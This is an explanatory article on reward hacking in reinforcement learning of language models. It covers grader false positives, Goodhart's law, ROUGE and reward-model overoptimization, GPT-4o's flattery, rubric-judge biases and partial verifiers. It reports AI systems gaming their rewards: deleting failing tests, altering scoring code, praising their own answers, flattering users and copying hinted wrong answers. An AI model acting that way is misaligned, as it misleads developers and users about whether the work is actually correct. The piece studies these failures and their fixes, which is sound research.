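# Proxy metrics, tool-use shortcuts and self-evaluation loopholes: how flaws in training environments teach AI systems to score well and get the task wrong

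## How reward and task correctness come apart

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more common. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to continue text, especially for mathematics, programming and work with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They want a sound proof, a repaired program or a faithful summary, but training raises a score that a program or model computes as a stand-in for that result. When a high score doesn't require a correct result, training can produce a system that scores well and gets the task wrong. Engineers call this reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for models that learn unintended solutions with a high reward during training.

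The training environment consists of the tasks, the tools and the scoring program. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next word or action. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls, and the reward is the number the environment gives that attempt. The grader produces that number, and it can be a program, a set of tests, a second model or the policy itself. Task correctness means that the attempt does what the task's designers wanted, whatever its reward.

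### One training step

Take a single mathematics question. The policy samples its words with some randomness, so it can write eight different answers. Suppose the grader gives two of them a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. The average is 0.25. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average for the same prompt, which comes to 0.75 for the two accepted answers and −0.25 for the six rejected ones. For a group of G rollouts:

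A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_G) / G

The update then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages, positive or negative, produce larger changes. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) as encouraging responses with above-average rewards within the sampled group. The cycle repeats with new questions and fresh rollouts from the slightly changed policy.

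That subtraction doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so if one of the two accepted answers is wrong, its advantage is still 0.75. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is a false positive, and the update makes it more common, just as it would a right answer. A right answer that the grader rejects, perhaps for an unusual format, gets an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less common.

Comparing answers within one prompt also reinforces a trick more strongly on questions the model cannot solve than on easy ones. Suppose a trick makes the grader accept wrong answers on every question. On an easy question, where seven of eight answers are accepted, each accepted answer has an advantage of only 0.125, whether or not it used the trick. On a hard question, where the only accepted answer used the trick, that answer has an advantage of 0.875, so the push towards the trick is seven times as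 strong.

The original GRPO adds to this by also dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed. The lone false positive gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with 1 for an accepted answer in an evenly split group. Without the division, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5. The paper's corrected version of the algorithm removes the division.

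Training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs. Liu and colleagues note that if the starting model never samples a right answer, there is no reward to learn from. The same is true of tricks, but this limit offers little protection at the current scale of training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection trained its Beam model on more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If a trick worked in every task and the starting model found it once in a million attempts, it would occur about a hundred times in such a run, even if the updates did not make it more common.

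### Two common graders

For chat and other open-ended writing, developers often use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to predict which outputs people would rate higher. Its predictions are reliable only for text that resembles its training data. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs of the model being trained have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the outputs close to text that the reward model can score accurately.

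For mathematics and code, developers usually prefer a verifier, a grader that checks an answer automatically and returns pass or fail. Training with one is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Liu and colleagues argue that rule-based verifiers remove the worry about drifting away from familiar text, so the KL penalty can be dropped, which saves memory and computation and may improve results. They are right about drift, since a fixed rule grades an answer the same way wherever the policy moves. But a rule that accepts certain wrong answers will keep accepting them as they become more common, and without the penalty nothing holds the policy near its starting point.

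### Goodhart's law and the boat race

Economists had met the problem decades earlier, in monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England found a stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and used it to argue for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for M3, the broad measure of money that the Bank used as its main gauge, though it held for the narrower measure, M1. Goodhart (1997), who had been an adviser at the Bank, recalled in *Whither Now?* that the same thing happened in most developed countries, and that the measure the central bank had chosen almost always failed worst. He attributed much of the British failure to the lifting of controls. Banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed, and M3 grew much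 faster than incomes could explain.

Goodhart turned the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the usual wording, which Goodhart (2006) repeats, any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article on university audits, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska note in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin. They also describe a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a nail factory meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail.

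In those cases people noticed a loophole and used it, but reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of behaviour without anyone noticing the loophole. The model happens on the behaviour through random sampling. If it scores higher than the other samples, it gets a positive advantage, and training makes it common.

In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just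 as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets made going in circles the optimal policy. The agent therefore did not fail to learn, and a more capable one would have found the lagoon sooner.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, and J_proxy(π) its average under the stand-in. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

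J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, which means that raising it never makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and none for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the attic is worth 1 and the other two are worth 2. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1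 point for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen alone scores 1, even though the attic and bedroom together are worth only 2.5.

These safe cases depend on a short list of possible policies. They disappear once policies can act at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. The argument is easiest for policies with memory, which can use a weighted coin at the start to choose between a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Any other policy π matches some weighting α of the coin in true reward and some weighting β in proxy reward. If α and β differ, the coin weighted halfway between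 them beats π on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable. If they are equal for every π, the two rewards rank all policies alike. A longer proof covers policies without memory, and considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not bring back the safe cases.

For a finite set of policies, like the robot's eight, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the policies differ enough in how often they visit each situation and take each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) tightened this condition. A language model samples its words, so it belongs with the random policies. But one network can reach only a small subset of all conceivable policies, and the impossibility proof may not cover that subset.

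A proxy reward that can be hacked won't necessarily be hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts any case where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite order, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. How much harm a flaw does depends on how often attempts exploit it and how quickly those attempts become more common during training.

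### The gap in numbers

C stands for task correctness and R for reward, and each is either 1 or 0 for a given answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from a mixed set, and the grader accepts all 300 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Then 50 of the 350 rewarded answers, or 14 percent, are wrong before the model has been trained on this reward. The table shows how these invented figures change under three possible outcomes of training.

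| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Rejected | Average R | Average C | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 300 | 50 | 650 | 35% | 30% | 14% |
| Both grow in step | 600 | 100 | 300 | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| Wrong answers grow faster | 350 | 450 | 200 | 80% | 35% | 56% |
| Wrong answers displace right ones | 200 | 700 | 100 | 90% | 20% | 78% |

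A developer who watches only the average reward sees improvement in every row, even though the worst model has the highest average. Wrong answers can increase faster than right ones because solving a hard question takes an ability the model may lack, while a trick that works on one question often works on others.

Which of these outcomes counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as training on a proxy that correlates with the true reward and ending with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. Only the last row meets this definition. In the row above it, more than half of the rewarded answers are wrong, but correct answers still rose from 30 to 35 percent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It is suited to judging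 whether training did more harm than good. The last column is more useful for finding the flaw in an environment, because it isolates the attempts that earned reward but failed the task.

### Three kinds of flaw

Those wrong answers got through because of what the grader takes in, or fails to take in, and the flaws can be sorted accordingly.

A proxy metric measures too little of the output. Its score correlates with correctness but leaves out something that correctness depends on.

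When a grader checks only the final number in a physics solution, a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

In a tool-use shortcut, the reward depends on something the model can read, change or skip with its tools, such as an answer key on disk, a test file or a check.

> An agent has to repair a program until all the tests pass.
> It deletes the test that fails.

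NIST explains that tools give agents many new and unintended ways to reach a solution, because executing code lets an agent act on its environment very flexibly. Its examples come from evaluations of finished models and include models altering scoring code and looking up benchmark answers on the web.

In a self-evaluation loophole, the model's own judgement or report is one of the inputs to its reward.

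Suppose a model writes an essay and marks it out of ten, and the mark is its reward. It can get the highest reward by giving every essay a ten, whether or not the essay is good.

The judgement can also be a vote among the model's own answers. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that training on such a vote made a model's answers collapse onto fixed choices, while training on the true answers moved the model towards correct ones.

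A new case can be classified by how one wrong attempt earned reward. If the grader relied on the model's own verdict or report, the case is a self-evaluation loophole. If the attempt depended on using a tool to read, change or avoid something behind the reward, it is a tool-use shortcut. If the output alone was enough because the grader didn't check the part that was wrong, it is a proxy-metric case. The boat is a proxy-metric case because the game counted the targets accurately but didn't count reaching the finish line, and the agent neither touched the counter nor supplied its own score.

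The boundaries between these categories are imprecise, as they are in an older distinction between reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that generates the reward, and reward gaming, in which it leaves that process alone. Skalse and colleagues call that distinction "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering as well. The deleted test is similarly hard to classify, because it could also be described as a flawed proxy metric, a score that doesn't account for how many tests are left. It counts as a tool-use shortcut because deleting the test allowed the broken program to pass.

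## Summaries and chat replies trained on quality scores

Before reward models and verifiers became common, developers trained language models on proxy metrics. For summaries, the usual metric was ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In its simplest form, each score is the share of the reference that the summary reproduces.

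Lin (2004), who introduced ROUGE, used the reference summary "police killed the gunman" as an example. "The gunman kill police" scores the same as "police kill the gunman" on single words and on word pairs, even though it reverses who was killed. ROUGE-L scores them differently because it depends on word order. But two other candidates for the same reference show that a false summary can beat a true one on all three measures.

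| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police killed the hostage | No | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| officers shot the gunman dead | Yes | 2/4 | 1/3 | 2/4 |

ROUGE scores a summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. A false summary can therefore score higher than a true one if it copies the reference except for the one word that makes it false, while the true summary describes the same event in different words.

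### Training on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used ROUGE-L as the reward for a model that summarised CNN and Daily Mail news articles. For each article, the model wrote one summary by random sampling and another by taking its most probable word at every step. The update compared the sampled summary's score with the second summary's score, whereas GRPO uses a group average for this comparison.

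They compared this model with one trained only to imitate human summaries word by word, and with a third trained both ways. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
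| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest ratings from people. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton had beaten Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The ROUGE-trained summary attributed Hamilton's results to Button and ended with "In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

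Adding imitation back into the training restored readability. It isn't clear whether it also made the summaries more accurate, because the raters scored only readability and relevance. The mixed model's summary of the same article described Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain". The imitation model had also invented a claim about him, so ROUGE training can't be the only cause of false statements. In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues report the score of 41.16 alongside the finding that people rated their model's summaries more highly, but the two results come from different models.

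### A reward model in place of ROUGE

Three years later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and published 64,832 of these comparisons. The reward model gives each summary a score and is trained so that the difference between two scores predicts the probability that a person would choose one summary over the other. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead means 73 percent. The team then trained the policy to write summaries that scored higher, with a KL penalty.

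Training on quality scores worked much better than imitation. People preferred the summaries of a score-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. For an imitation model ten times its size, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference rates by only about 5 points.

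ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with people on about 57 percent of pairs written by the imitation models, but on only about 50 percent, no better than chance, of pairs written by the model trained on human feedback.

The reward model was also reliable only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first. With further training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less.

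The final policies had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting models. A policy at a KL of about 250 summarized a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A summary about a broken fridge contained the same misspelling and the plea "pls halp". Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

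Tests of the final reward models found weaknesses that a policy could exploit. The models favoured longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76 percent of the time. On a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end in about two cases out of three. The "pls halp" endings may be an exaggerated form of the same preference. The larger model mostly avoided that mistake, but it scored a post's title printed twice above the single title in about 42 percent of cases, compared with about 15 percent for the smaller model.

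### Where the curve peaks

Measuring this rise and fall with human judges is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and could score its answers with both the proxy and the gold model at any point in training.

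The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, this curve fitted the gold score R in reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy's score counts as zero, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score stops rising where the slope of the curve is zero:

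α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this distance into the formula gives a peak height of β times d. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, at e (about 2.72) times the peak's distance from the start. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training.

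The table uses invented values to show how the curve behaves. α is 1 throughout, and the two right-hand columns use different values of β.

| KL divergence | Gold score, β = 0.40 | Gold score, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 41 | 1.65 | 2.24 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |
| 250 | −1.65 | 0.53 |

With β at 0.40, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 20. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL of about 41 and makes the peak score a quarter higher. In the experiments, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy reward model, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore allows more training before the gold score starts to fall, but the formula still has a peak for any positive β.

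Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and selects whichever of its n answers the proxy scores highest. The curve for this method was d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this form using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well, though it probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

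Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may reward length itself, and the policy can keep adding words after they stop helping. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each point gained on the proxy then comes with an average gain of half a point in the gold score, so the gold score still goes up.

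The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. In these experiments, a policy's gold score depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, developers still need to know when to stop, and they can't tell from the proxy score because it keeps rising.

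A larger policy did not exploit the proxy faster. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Training the proxy on more comparisons helped once there were more than about 2,000. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this by treating the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting policy as separate budgets.

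Gathering fresh comparisons during training should also help. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round and the same constants throughout, the formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

The same curve fits methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard and found that the curve had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests length is only one of the features a policy can exploit.

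The gold model makes the measurements precise, but it leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want. Gao and colleagues also expected their curves not to hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, an ability their GPT-3 series models lacked.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The difference between what people choose and what serves them caused a problem in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update made it too flattering. OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.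 A thumbs-down often signals a real problem, but users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

The update reached all users on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

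This made the model's answers less accurate. If someone asks whether a rash plan is sensible and the model praises it, the answer is wrong, however pleasant the conversation. OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figure for how often this happened. It did not publish a comparison between models trained with and without the new reward, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

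OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the update, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial had the same weakness as the new reward because it measured whether people liked the answers, using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

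### Goblins in later models

A second OpenAI case involved the reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned goblins or gremlins. When the company compared answers to the same problems with and without these words, the reward favoured the answers with them in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked.

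The company first saw the habit clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Nerdy later accounted for only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

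OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added instructions in Codex, its coding tool, for the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

Unlike the flattery, the goblin metaphors were not reported to make answers less correct. The case matters because a flaw in the reward for a rarely used setting changed answers throughout the product. If a reward favoured false but reassuring statements, they could spread in the same way, and users would find them harder to notice than goblin metaphors.

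### Rubrics and AI judges

Many developers now use rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, such as health advice and creative writing, that the automatic checkers for mathematics and code cannot grade. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a written list of criteria. A rubric for medical advice might require the answer to name the warning signs of an emergency. This method makes the judge's biases part of the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have already reported models that learned to flatter, write at length or praise their own answers.

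Such cases are hard to study because a judge has many biases at once and nobody can observe the true quality of an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen habit. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the total score. They tracked the rubric score separately as a measure of quality, although it also came from a language model and may have had its own biases.

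They tested four habits on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health advice. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. They dated its start to the point where the bonus had clearly made the total diverge from the rubric score and the habit had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table also gives each model's score on a separate benchmark for its kind of task.

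| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | Kind closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

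Without a planted bias, training raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six hacked models did worse than that. The three trained on instructions and the health model that praised itself ended below their starting point. The other two health models improved slightly but lost most of the gain that training could have brought. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as requiring a fall below the starting policy, so these two models' benchmark scores would not count.

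The odds ratio helps explain when hacking began. It compares the odds of finding the habit in good answers with the odds of finding it in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means that the habit was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for habits with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a habit is more common in good answers, training on the rubric reinforces it along with those answers, while a habit found mostly in bad answers has to overcome the pressure against them. The pattern held when they changed the size of the bonus, but the evidence comes from six combinations and one small model.

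Once hacking began, it spread faster for habits the model could produce more easily. When told directly to use the three-part structure, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for each of the other habits. The structure also spread much more slowly than the others in training. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

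Three of these habits come from proxy-metric flaws, in which the judge rewarded a surface feature of the text. Self-praise is closer to a self-evaluation loophole, because the model raised its reward by praising its own answer.

A second AI judge may not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark also judged by a language model, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewarded the learned habits.

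An AI agent that searched the training records for the start of hacking did better, though it did not see the separate rubric scores or the planted bias. Its best version missed the reference step by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which read a few answers at fixed intervals, raised no alarm in three of the runs, and showing them the rewards did not help. A kind closing phrase looks normal in a single answer, but the agent could compare answers from early and late in training and see that the phrase had become routine.

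## Checkers that test only part of an answer or program

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the judge, but a pass shows only that the attempt satisfied the check. If the check covers only part of the task, the pass is still a proxy metric.

Suppose an answer consists of six pairs of digits, and the verifier checks only the last pair. A model gets each pair right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average reward is 0.80, but the whole answer is right with probability 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. If training perfects the last pair and leaves the others unchanged, the reward rises to 1.00 but the probability of a correct answer rises only to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The other five pairs don't affect the reward, so if their accuracy then fell from 80 to 50 percent, the reward would stay at 1.00 while the probability of a correct answer fell to about 0.03.

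### Twelve digits, two of them checked

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, gave a small language model a digit-conversion task. Each prompt contains six digits and a rule that turns every 1 into one pair of digits and every 2 into another. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 112122 becomes 12 12 21 12 21 21. The verifier checks only the last pair, which is 21 in this example. The prompt also offers a hint, a twelve-digit answer with the right last pair and at least one mistake in the first ten digits. Copying the hint in the required format always earns the reward, even though the full answer is wrong.

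Moya and colleagues taught Qwen2-0.5B this trick before reinforcement learning by training it on both correct solutions and copies of the hint. In the last part of this training, 30 percent of the examples solved the task, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent had a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, sampling eight answers to each of two prompts per round. The table gives results on test prompts, averaged over five runs, and includes two versions of a correction that uses audits.

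| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Training with GRPO alone made the model almost always wrong and almost always rewarded after only 320 sampled answers. When the model started from a different mixture of examples, its correctness fell from 31.2 to 0.5 percent. Both results meet the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, because the model ended up worse than it started. They show how fast training can amplify a shortcut the model has already learned, but give little evidence about how often a model would find one unaided.

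### Why the wrong answers grew

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a right answer, so correctness is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change during training, correctness changes at the rate

(1 − q)p′ − pq′

The first term is the gain from having more answers accepted, and the second is the loss from a larger share of those answers being wrong. Correctness falls when the loss is larger than the gain.

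Training can raise q even though right and wrong accepted answers earn the same reward, because it reinforces an accepted answer more when the model already produces it more often. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model produces the right one with probability 0.3, a wrong one that the verifier accepts with probability 0.4, and a rejected one with probability 0.3. In the simplest model of training, each accepted answer's raw score rises in proportion to that answer's probability times the probability of rejection, which is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the right answer and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the wrong one. The wrong answer's lead therefore grows. The digit experiment started in a similar position, with 39.1 percent accepted errors and 30.5 percent right answers.

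In a real network, an update that makes one answer more likely also affects others. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log-probabilities of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each is a vector showing how changes to the network's weights would make that group more likely. Moya and colleagues proved that, when training follows the exact gradient, q grows if and only if

(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

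The second term is never negative, and for fixed gradients it increases with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. If the first term is negative enough, it stops the errors from becoming more common.

In simulations with a much simpler policy, the trend in correctness depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 50 percent, correctness fell throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it kept rising.

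### What audits add

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only the training records cannot guarantee detection of these errors. Their argument compares two runs with the same verifier, prompts and random choices. In one run every accepted answer is right, while in the other some are wrong. Both runs produce the same answers, rewards and weight updates, so the monitor must produce the same result for both. Someone who knows the task can also check the answers directly. For example, converting the first few digits by hand would expose the copied hint.

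An audit shows whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues used audited answers to estimate which weight changes made accepted errors more likely, then moved the weights the other way. This correction can also suppress correct answers, because the same weights produce both, so they removed the part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance keeps rising as before, any fall in accepted errors must come with a rise in correct answers.

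Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run and still brought correctness to 95.2 percent. With full auditing, a cruder correction that skipped the adjustment for acceptance reached 98.4 percent, slightly above the refined version's 97.2 percent, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds, it had reached 65.6 percent on a separate set of prompts, compared with 85.0 percent for the refined version. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which answers were wrong. In this task, a program could check every answer exactly, but a developer who had such a program would simply use it as the verifier. Audits are useful when a full check is impractical to run on every answer, and in that case the audits may also contain mistakes.

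### Tests that miss bugs

Ordinary software tests are partial checks too, because they try a program on a limited set of inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports on a search for wrong repairs that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The search found such a repair for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks.

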